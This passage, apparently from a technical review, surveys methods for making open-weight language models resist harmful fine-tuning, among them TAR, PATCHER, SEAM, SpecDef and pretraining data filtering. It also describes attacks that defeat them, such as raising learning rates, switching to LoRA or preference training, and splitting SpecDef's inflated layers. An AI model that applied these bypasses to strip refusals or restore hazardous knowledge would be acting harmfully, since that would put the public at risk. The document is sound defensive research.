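$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \big\|h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text. The second part keeps the model's activations $h$ on ordinary text close to those of $\theta_0$, the model before tamper-resistance training.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of tamper-resistance loss made a large difference. MLAC's approach of negating the attacker's loss worked badly here. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. For weapons knowledge, TAR instead maximizes the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

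$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the aim is an attacked model that can only guess. Eventually the entropy stayed high along the whole simulated run.

For refusals, TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model:

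$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta}(y_s\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta}(y_h\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_s$ is a refusal, $y_h$ is a harmful answer and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model. The loss is low when the model has shifted toward the refusal and away from the harmful answer. TAR computes this loss after the simulated attack, so it rewards parameters that preserve the model's preference for refusing through harmful fine-tuning.

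### What TAR achieved

The main test used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing gets 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each model, each for 500 steps by default. The table compares TAR with the best of four other knowledge-blocking methods. It shows accuracy in percent, and lower is safer.

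| Subject | No defense | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other method after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

In one biosecurity attack, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, which means the model typically assigned the correct next token a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. Another method's safeguard failed in fewer than 20 steps. Among simulated runs of 8 to 64 steps, longer runs also gave longer protection.

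The training substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects, by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 12.6 points for the biosecurity model. Lowering the weight on tamper resistance reduced that model's drop to about 5 points, but raised average accuracy on hazardous questions after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original model, and its score on a test of conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Refusals may be harder to protect because a model that refuses still has what it needs to answer, whereas an attacker who wants forbidden knowledge has to rebuild something the safeguard has scrambled.

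TAR's protection depended closely on which attacks its training simulated. An early version failed against an attacker who trained the model first on ordinary text and then on hazardous text. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulation, accuracy on hazardous questions after the 500-step version fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average result across all 26 attacks also improved by nearly 10 points. So a developer can fix a known weakness, and the fix also helps against some other attacks.

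The other episode was an accident. A software default had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks used data orders that the simulated attacks had also used. After the researchers fixed this, protection still held consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it depended on how the data was shuffled. A designer would not normally think to list the order of the examples as an assumption. The revised results also showed uneven protection against attacks that train a small set of added parameters and against some learning rates outside the simulated range. Later tests covered this weakness more fully.

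### An attack generator instead of a training run

In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal replace simulated fine-tuning steps with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. It takes as input the activations that a harmful request produces inside the language model and generates a LoRA patch intended to make the model comply. Generating a patch takes one pass through the hypernetwork, which they say is orders of magnitude faster than a single fine-tuning step.

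The two networks take turns. In the attacker's turn, the hypernetwork learns to lower

$$-\log\sigma\big(\pi(y_h\mid x) - \pi(y_s\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the patched model's log-probability for an answer. In the defender's turn, the language model learns to lower the same expression with the harmful answer and the refusal exchanged, while the hypernetwork's parameters stay fixed. The defender trains only its own LoRA weights. A separate loss, computed without the patch, keeps the model useful and close to the original. Because a formula links the patch to the model's activations, gradients can pass through the attack exactly, and the method avoids the first-order shortcut.

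The hypernetwork that simulates the attacker can tailor a patch to each request, which gives it more freedom than a real fine-tuning run, where one set of changed weights has to serve every request. But it can make only low-rank changes of a kind it has learned to find. Sanyal and colleagues define their attacker as someone with full access to the weights and no fixed method or budget, but the training covers only these patches, so protection against a long fine-tuning run over all parameters is an extrapolation.

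The AntiDote paper reports that its method was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier methods across 52 attacks and reduced performance on standard tests by less than 0.5%. The experiments used ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The 52 attacks include jailbreak prompts, which don't change the model's weights, so the 27.4% figure can't be read as a measure of resistance to fine-tuning.

### Longer runs and reused attack vectors

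TAR's designers found that longer simulated runs helped, but TAR needs a fresh run for every defensive update. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, makes longer runs practical by using each one for many updates.

It alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, over all parameters. The total displacement, $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$, is the attack vector. In the defense stage, it trains the original model for 1,000 steps on refusals, with the loss

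$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)$$

and $\alpha = 0.5$. The model has to refuse both as it is and with the attack vector added. PATCHER then computes a new vector from the updated model, and goes through the whole cycle 15 times. That makes 4,500 simulated attack steps for 15,000 defense steps. A fresh 300-step attack for every defense step would take 4.5 million.

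*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* justifies both ideas with bounds on the gradient error. The first bound, given in the previous section, includes the error of the first-order shortcut and the term $\eta M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})$. This term arises because the developer measures the refusal gradient too early, at step $T_{\text{train}}$. In each step that the simulation omits, the parameters move by $\eta$ times the harmful gradient, which is at most $G$ times the refusal gradient. The refusal gradient changes by at most $M_+$ times that movement, and adding up these changes over the omitted steps gives the term.

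The bound falls as the number of simulated steps rises, but not by enough to explain how much the extra steps helped. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and improved quickly up to 300, after which the gains diminished. For a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps lowers this approximate bound by at most 13%, whatever the constants are. Both bounds also apply to plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step for each parameter separately.

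Reusing an attack vector for $k$ steps adds a further error of about

$$\eta^2 M_-\,M_+\,T\,k$$

when the simulated and real runs both have $T$ steps. Because the learning rate is squared, this is small for a small $\eta$. Relative to the error from the shortcut, $\eta M_- T$, it is a factor of $\eta M_+ k$. With PATCHER's learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 reuses, that factor is 0.01 if the curvature limit $M_+$ is 1, but it reaches 1 if the limit is 100. In practice reuse did have a cost. After an attack with harmful data from a collection called BeaverTails, attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% when PATCHER replaced the vector every 200 steps, 11.0% at every 500 and 18.2% at every 1,000.

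### PATCHER's results and the assumed data

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test attacker fine-tuned each version of it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that the attacked model fully carried out, as judged by another language model, Qwen3-Max. Each column is a different source of harmful examples.

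| Defense | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety fine-tuning | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Vaccine and Booster did no better than plain safety fine-tuning in most of these tests. Their designers had trained and tested them with LoRA, but here the attacker changed every parameter.

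TAR's poor result of 91.2% may reflect a short training run more than the method itself. The PATCHER researchers gave TAR 250 outer updates to match the other methods' training budgets, while plain safety fine-tuning had 15,000 steps of refusal training. TAR is also supposed to start from a model that already has a safeguard, and the models in this comparison started without one. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers instead tested the checkpoint released by TAR's developers. Attack success on AdvBench was 80.8% for that checkpoint, compared with 90.7% for plain safety fine-tuning and 56.4% for PATCHER.

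PATCHER's lead also depends on which model grades the answers. With four other language models as judges, its AdvBench figure after the BeaverTails attack was between 14.0% and 21.9%, close to the original 18.2%. The figure for plain safety fine-tuning dropped from 56.0% to between 19.5% and 31.1%, which cuts the lead from 38 points to between 5 and 9. PATCHER still had the lower figure under every judge, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than it appears from the main table.

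The table's columns differ in how closely the attacker's data resembles the data the developer assumed. PATCHER's simulated attacks used BeaverTails. In the first test attack, which used other examples from BeaverTails, PATCHER cut attack success by 67.5% relative to plain safety fine-tuning. The cut was 47% when the attack used PKU-SafeRLHF, which was built by some of the researchers who made BeaverTails. It was 6% with Toxic-DPO, which comes from a different source, and that difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

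This is partly because Toxic-DPO is a stronger attack, since it also raised the figure for plain safety fine-tuning by 20 points. But PATCHER's figure rose by 53 points. The theory gives a reason to expect the larger rise, because its first bound assumes that the simulated and real attackers train on the same data. An attack vector shows where one kind of data pushes the parameters, and different data can push them elsewhere.

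Some of the protection carried over to unfamiliar training data. In models attacked with Toxic-DPO, harmful requests from BeaverTails succeeded 15.7% of the time with PATCHER and 25.2% with plain safety fine-tuning. On a third set of requests, HEx-PHI, the rates were 57.3% and 71.1%. But the 18.2% applies to an attacker who draws from the developer's own collection, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

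### What the simulations hold fixed

These methods mostly vary the data, the number of steps or the learning rate, which are three of the eight things a designer has to specify. None varies all three widely.

| Method | Varies in training | Holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Examples, learning rate, run length up to 16 steps | One harmful task, fine-tuning of the whole model |
| Vaccine | Direction of the disturbance | Size of the disturbance |
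| Booster | Examples | One source of harmful data, one step of set length, LoRA weights |
| TAR | Data mixture, learning rate, run length up to 64 steps | Supervised fine-tuning of all parameters |
| AntiDote | The patch, for each request | Low-rank changes, the preference loss |
| PATCHER | Examples, starting parameters | One source of harmful data, 300 steps, one learning rate and optimizer, all parameters |

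The other items stay fixed in all six methods, each of which assumes a hostile goal, one kind of access and one measure of success. None of the simulated attackers can look at the finished defense and switch to a different kind of training. MLAC and AntiDote let the attacker keep learning as the defense improves, but only within a form of attack that the developer chose.

The PATCHER researchers tested several such switches on their own method. Preference training, which makes refusals less probable and harmful answers more probable, brought attack success above 40%. PATCHER's training had simulated only attacks that raise the probability of harmful answers, and under preference training the model's refusals became much less probable after about 500 steps. An attacker who used LoRA at the simulated learning rate did about as well against PATCHER as against plain safety fine-tuning. At five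 times that rate, attack success rose above 60%, though PATCHER still did better than the other defenses.

Honest users also get less benefit from fine-tuning the PATCHER model with LoRA than from fine-tuning all its parameters. After LoRA fine-tuning at rank 32, the model solved 16.6% of the problems in a standard math test, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning. A model trained to be insensitive to changes in its weights may also respond less to small changes made for a good reason.

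The researchers suggest adding simulated attackers with other learning rates, optimizers and losses. Judging by TAR's results against the two-stage attack, this would probably work against the attacks they add. But each addition increases the compute needed for training.

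## Making weights slow or self-damaging to retrain

Defenses built around a simulated attacker protect best against training that resembles the simulation. Another approach is to give the released weights a property meant to disrupt harmful training more generally. Some designers try to make a model lose its general ability as it learns harmful behavior, while others try to make training too slow to be worth the effort.

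### Tying harmful learning to a loss of ability

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning in *SDD*. They paired about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, the answer to a request for help with cyberbullying is a short biography of J. K. Rowling. If an answer was close in meaning to the request, they drew another.

Harmful fine-tuning makes a harmful answer more probable and the model's current answer less probable. In most safety-trained models the current answer is a refusal, which the attacker wants to remove. In an SDD model it is fluent, informative text, and Chen and colleagues argue that making this text less probable weakens the model's ability to write such text in any context. This is doubtful, because a model could in principle stop writing about Rowling in reply to harmful requests and still write as before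 elsewhere. Their theorem shows only that general accuracy falls under some parameter settings in a much simplified model of a network, so the case for SDD rests on the experiments.

Chen and colleagues repeated the 2023 test on Llama-2-7b-Chat with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The SDD model's harmfulness rate stayed at 0% in all three cases, compared with 50% to 80% for the undefended model and 33% to 60% for TAR. On MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects, the SDD model scored 47.0% before any attack and 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations instead raised the score to 49.1%.

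Chen and colleagues caution that a harmfulness rate of zero does not rule out harmful replies, since it counts only those with the worst grade. Before any attack, the SDD model averaged 2.14 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for the original model, probably because it changes the subject instead of refusing. A variant that opens with a fixed refusal sentence before the irrelevant answer refused more often and resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well as the standard version.

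Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build the damage into the gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss $L_b$ on ordinary ones. A small step of harmful training changes the ordinary loss by about

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. When it is negative, each harmful step makes the model worse at ordinary text. The method, SEAM, therefore trains the model to make the cosine low:

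$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second trains the model to refuse. Lowering the cosine requires second derivatives, which SEAM estimates by recomputing each gradient at slightly shifted parameters. Training takes about three times as long with the cosine term as without it.

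Wang and colleagues attacked a SEAM-trained Llama-2-7b by fine-tuning it for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the attack lowered the model's average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%. When they left the cosine term out of the defense, the attacks barely affected general scores, which is good evidence that the term causes the damage. Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well on the SEAM-trained model as on the original.

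In a harder test, they trained the defense on seven of the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails and attacked it with examples from the other seven. They measured harmfulness as the average output of a classifier, in percent.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
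| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strong attacks wrecked the model, as the defense intended. The weakest attack, in the first row, is more worrying because it narrowly meets Wang and colleagues' definition of a compromised model, which is harmfulness above 10% with a general score still above 30%. Collapse also sets an attacker back less than the word "self-destructive" suggests. The downloaded file is still intact and the attacker can start again with gentler settings, so the defense has to work on every run the attack budget allows.

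Whether a SEAM model destroys itself also depends on what else is in the training data, because ordinary examples pull the parameters back toward general ability. When Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary examples mixed with 20% harmful ones, at one of the milder learning rates, harmfulness reached 9.5% for the SEAM model and 76.6% for the undefended model. The SEAM model resisted the harmful training strongly but did not destroy itself, since its general score was 50.8%. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also withstood attackers who added a term to the loss to preserve ordinary ability. They leave open how it would fare against attacks designed to teach the model one specific harmful task while keeping it capable.

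### Why one steep direction slows all the others

Slowing training down looks hopeless after the one-parameter example, where the developer flattened the harmful loss and the later trainer simply raised the learning rate. A second parameter can take that option away. Suppose the loss is

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10{,}000\,x^2 + y^2\right)$$

so the curvature is 10,000 in the $x$ direction and 1 in the $y$ direction. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-10{,}000\eta$ and $y$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.0002, the first factor is below $-1$, and $x$ swings from side to side in ever larger jumps. The trainer has to stay under that limit, where $y$ loses at most 0.02% of its remaining error per step. It takes about 5,000 steps for that error to shrink by a factor of $e$, or roughly 2.7, and about 23,000 for it to reach 1% of its starting value. If both curvatures were 1,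 a learning rate of 1 would finish the job in a single step.

The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa$, here 10,000. For bowl-shaped losses like this one, with the learning rate set to one over the largest curvature, a standard result is

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best setting. High curvature alone is not enough. If both directions had a curvature of 10,000, a learning rate of 0.0001 would again finish in one step.

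The example also has two weaknesses. First, if $y$ starts at 0, all the error is in the steep direction, and a learning rate of 0.0001 removes it in one step despite the large condition number. Second, steepness depends on the units. Substituting $x' = 100x$ turns the loss into $\tfrac{1}{2}(x'^2+y^2)$, which has no steep direction. AdamW does something similar by scaling each parameter separately, which works well if the steep direction belongs to a single parameter, but less well if it is a mixture of many, as it usually is in a neural network.

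### Immunization by condition number

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* turns the ratio into a training target, against an attacker who trains only a new final layer. If the released part is a matrix $\theta$ and the attacker's inputs form a matrix $X$, the Hessian of the attacker's squared-error loss is, up to a constant,

$$H = \theta^{\top}X^{\top}X\,\theta$$

The attacker's labels don't appear in it, so the developer can shape $H$ in advance with only a guess at the inputs. The aim is a large condition number for the harmful data and a small one for the data the model is supposed to handle. To raise the first, the method lowers the penalty

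$$R(H) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\|H\|_F^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ nonzero curvatures in $H$ and $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of their squares. The penalty is small when the smallest curvature is far below the rest. A companion penalty does the reverse for the useful data.

Harmful and useful data pass through the same $\theta$, so if their inputs vary most along the same directions, in the same order, no $\theta$ can make one slow to learn and the other fast. The method therefore assumes that harmful data looks different from useful data, and it can't work where the two differ only in how someone uses them.

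On a small house-price problem, the method multiplied the condition number of the "harmful" task by 19 and cut the other task's to about a twentieth. The results were weaker in deep networks. In the image classifier ResNet18, with car recognition standing in for the harmful task, the harmful task's condition number rose by a factor of only 2.4, and accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. If the number of training steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, an attacker would need 2.4 times as many. In a vision transformer, the condition number rose by a factor of 7.9, and accuracy on the original task rose slightly.

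In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models and corrected the theory. The inequality above gives the slowest possible progress, and training can be much faster, as it is when $y$ starts at 0. Their bounds also depend on the size of the gradients during training, so their method, BECON, adds a term much like Booster's to keep the harmful gradients small.

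Most of BECON's benefit comes from the term that keeps gradients on harmful data small. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, a Llama-2-7B with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time. Raising the condition number reduced this to 20.1%, small gradients reduced it to 10.4%, and both together reduced it to 3.7%. To keep the computation manageable, BECON approximates the condition number by using the largest and smallest gradients among small batches of harmful data in place of the largest and smallest curvatures. This approximation rewards one large gradient while the other term rewards small ones, which may partly explain why raising the condition number alone helped so little.

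Shrinking the gradients has the same weakness as flattening the loss, because a higher learning rate can offset it. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a model defended with BECON on purely harmful data, it gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time at a learning rate of 0.00001, 34.3% at 0.00005 and 54.5% at 0.001. At the highest learning rate, the results for TAR and RepNoise, a defense that makes the model's representations of harmful text resemble random noise, were within two percentage points of 54.5%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON also lowered accuracy on the ARC-Easy science exam from 76.3% to 71.7%.

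### SpecDef: the same function with steeper weights

SpecDef, a method from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), raises the curvature without any training. It rewrites some of the model's weight matrices so that the model computes the same function but becomes much harder to train.

For example, suppose part of a network multiplies its input by $b = 2$ and then by $c = 1$. If the developer changes these to $b = 20{,}000$ and $c = 0.0001$, the output stays the same for every input. But with a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the curvature in the direction of $c$ is $b^2$, which rises from 4 to 400 million, so the largest stable learning rate falls from 0.5 to 0.000000005. Training at that rate can still adjust $c$, which only has to move a tiny distance, but it can hardly move weights elsewhere in the network, where the curvature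 is ordinary.

For a matrix, the equivalent of $b$ is its set of singular values, the amounts by which it stretches inputs along different directions. Any matrix $W$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values and $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect. SpecDef works as follows.

1. Choose a few layers, at random in most of the experiments.
2. In each, multiply the largest 25 singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which changes $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma'$.
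3. Insert a compensating layer $C = U\,\Sigma\,\Sigma'^{-1}U^{\top}$ directly after it.

The two layers multiply out to the original matrix:

$$C\,W' = U\Sigma\Sigma'^{-1}U^{\top}\;U\Sigma' V^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top} = W$$

Rosati and colleagues prove that this raises the largest curvature of the loss to at least

$$\sigma(A)\;\sigma_1(W')\;\sigma(B)\;\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

where $\sigma_1(W')$ is the inflated singular value, $\sigma(A)$ and $\sigma(B)$ are singular values of terms that come from the surrounding network and data, and the angles measure how well the directions of these matrices line up. If a cosine is zero, the result guarantees nothing. Inflating 25 values in several layers makes a good alignment more likely.

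Rosati and colleagues observe that many language models fail to learn at learning rates below about 0.000001. If the curvature makes every higher rate unstable, the trainer has no workable rate left. This suggests setting $\alpha$ to around a million, though smaller values were sometimes enough. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, even an $\alpha$ of one billion changed scores on standard tests by no more than about a point.

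### The learning-rate sweep

To compare SpecDef with earlier work, Rosati and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to models whose developers had suppressed it. They trained each model for at most 510 steps on 1,020 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 255 others. They stopped a run early if the model scored above 60% or if its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They called the second outcome divergence and counted it as a success for the defense. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for some of the methods. RMU steers the model's activations on hazardous text toward random values.

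| Defense | Rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 10,000 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR resisted retraining for all 510 steps and ended with a score of 30.7%, barely above where it started. At ten times that rate, it failed after about 66 steps. All ten earlier defenses in the sweep failed at a learning rate of 0.00003. A model trained on filtered data lasted the longest of these, at 126 steps.

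TAR may have succeeded at the lowest learning rate partly because of the time limit. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is a crude measure of how far training has gone. TAR failed when this product reached 0.00063 at a rate of 0.000005 and 0.00066 at 0.00001. The run at 0.000001 stopped at 0.00051, so it may have ended before TAR would have failed. At the higher rates, an attacker needed about three to seven times as many steps as with no defense, but this is still very little extra work.

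Reaching the 60% target takes more than recovering suppressed knowledge, since even the undefended model started at 48.2% and had to be trained on questions like those in the test to get there. An attacker with only textbooks to train on might find all of these defenses harder to beat. But any practical defense has to withstand a change of learning rate, because that is one of the first things an ordinary engineer would try.

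### SpecDef under other kinds of training

The SpecDef runs in the table diverged within about ten steps, with scores at or below chance. In the harmful fine-tuning tests, with $\alpha$ at 10,000 and learning rates up to 0.00001, some runs on Llama-3.1-8B diverged, but others reached the target of 60% harmful answers first. At the lowest learning rate this took 10 to 20 steps, whereas the undefended model needed 293. The classifier sometimes labels garbled text as harmful, so these figures may overstate the harm. With $\alpha$ at one million, every run diverged.

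GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned with LoRA, behaved similarly. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the undefended model took 580 steps to reach the harmful target. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the runs ended after 16 steps on average, and at least one reached the target before diverging. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, all runs diverged.

Inflating the weights too little can be worse than not inflating them at all. Rosati and colleagues explain that inflated weights produce larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as the steps remain stable. The developer has to choose $\alpha$ high enough for every kind of training that matters, and the value needed differed between relearning biology and learning harmful answers.

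Optimizers that account for curvature are a natural choice for an adaptive attacker because they adjust for steep directions. Rosati and colleagues tested three in the biology experiment. Two, Sophia and AdaHessian, estimate curvature separately for each parameter. Every Sophia run diverged with $\alpha$ at 1,000, and every AdaHessian run diverged at 10,000. The third, Muon, which evens out the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix, did best. At its highest learning rate, it needed 316 steps on the undefended model but only 140 with $\alpha$ at 1,000. Every Muon run diverged once $\alpha$ reached 100,000.

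These results show that SpecDef can withstand a change of optimizer, but they are less informative about whether it can withstand longer training. In the experiments, 0.000001 counts as the lowest useful learning rate partly because no run at a lower rate converged within 510 steps. A trainer prepared to run for 50,000 steps might find a lower rate that works.

### Undoing the steepness

SpecDef's weakness is that it can be reversed, like the change of units in the two-parameter example. The developer made the loss steep by rewriting the weights without changing the function, and anyone with the weights can rewrite them again. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognizes the inserted layers can merge them into the neighboring layers. They didn't try to hide the inserted layers, because they could prove that hiding them would not be enough.

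Their theorem applies even if the attacker can't find the original weights. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of the model's $n$ weight matrices. By adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers, an attacker can rewrite the network so that the largest singular value is no more than

$$M^{1/k}$$

An attacker can replace a layer that stretches its input by a large factor with several layers that each stretch it less. Stretching by a million is the same as stretching by 100 three times. If the developer gives a layer a largest singular value of $M$, and training is stable with singular values up to $m$, the attacker needs about $k = \ln M/\ln m$ layers to replace it. With $m = 100$, the attacker needs three layers when $M$ is a million and five when it is a billion. The size of the model grows in proportion to $k$, whereas the developer has to multiply $M$ by 100 to force one more layer per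 original layer.

In a test on one treated layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one added layer was enough to restore relearning when $\alpha$ was 100,000, two when it was a million and three when it was a billion. Treating every layer increased the memory and computation the attack needed. For SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, Rosati and colleagues had to enlarge the treated model by a factor of about 4 to undo an $\alpha$ of 100,000, 6 for a million and 10 for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

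Those factors rise faster than the formula suggests. If $k$ grew with the logarithm of $\alpha$, going from 100,000 to ten million would raise the factor from 4 to 5.6, but the measured factor is 10. The theorem limits each singular value separately, but signals pass through every layer, and even moderate stretching adds up over many layers. So the theorem doesn't determine the overhead of restoring normal training in a real network. The measured overhead is still low compared with training a capable model from scratch.

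### How far the limit reaches

A second theorem is meant to show that the first covers more than SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues prove that a rewriting that preserves the network's function can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, provided that the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between those matrices don't amplify signals or their derivatives too much. The first theorem then applies to every defense of this type. The proofs are for simple feed-forward networks, and extending them to architectures such as transformers requires further technical assumptions.

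Rosati and colleagues also conclude that any method that works by maximizing the training time for unsafe objectives is open to the same attack. This is broader than the theorems, because training can also be slow when it gets stuck in a poor solution or when the parameters have a long way to go. They set aside the first possibility because such traps are rare and hard to find on purpose, and the second because a pretrained model is usually close to good settings for a new task. Both arguments are reasonable readings of earlier research but not proofs, and the second is less convincing for a task that requires knowledge the model never had.

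The theorems don't cover SEAM and SDD either, since these methods change what the model computes and aim to make harmful training destructive rather than slow. A network rewritten with gentler layers would still compute the same function, and the theorems don't imply that harmful training would stop damaging it. SEAM and SDD are instead vulnerable to, for example, gentle training settings and ordinary data mixed in with the harmful examples.

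Rosati and colleagues distinguish between a safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense, and a security regime, where motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. They recommend methods that slow retraining for the safety regime only, for example to stop users from accidentally removing a model's refusals. In the security regime, they expect these methods to deter people with little skill or money but not a state that wants to develop weapons.

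SpecDef fits the safety regime less well than this suggests, because it also blocks training on harmless data. It preserves the refusals only by preventing all fine-tuning, which gives well-meaning users a reason to look for a way around it. The two regimes are also hard to keep separate once the weights are public, because one skilled person can undo the defense and upload a copy that everyone else can fine-tune as usual.

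## Removing knowledge that later training would need

SpecDef leaves a model's dangerous abilities in place and tries to stop anyone from training the model further. A developer can instead try to release a model that never had those abilities, or has lost them.

In the 2023 experiments, ten harmful examples were enough to unlock harmful answers because the models already contained the knowledge. A model that was never trained on a subject would learn little from ten examples beyond what they contain. A later trainer would therefore have to teach it the subject, which takes material that covers the subject and enough training to get it into the parameters. The aim is to leave the parameters far from good settings for one particular task.

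### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to remove the knowledge from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology and lists their key terms.
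2. A program searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training set.
3. A classifier, which is a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous.
4. The program drops documents above a chosen threshold.

The strongest filter removes every document that the word search flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there, so the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

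Measuring what a model doesn't know is hard because it can sometimes guess the right answer from the choices alone. On WMDP-Bio, the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored above chance on the first version and at chance on the second, with no visible loss on unrelated subjects.

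O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text. Earlier defenses of that kind usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

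Teaching the models false biology on top of the filtering did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the final training phase. Adding them often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

### How good the filter has to be

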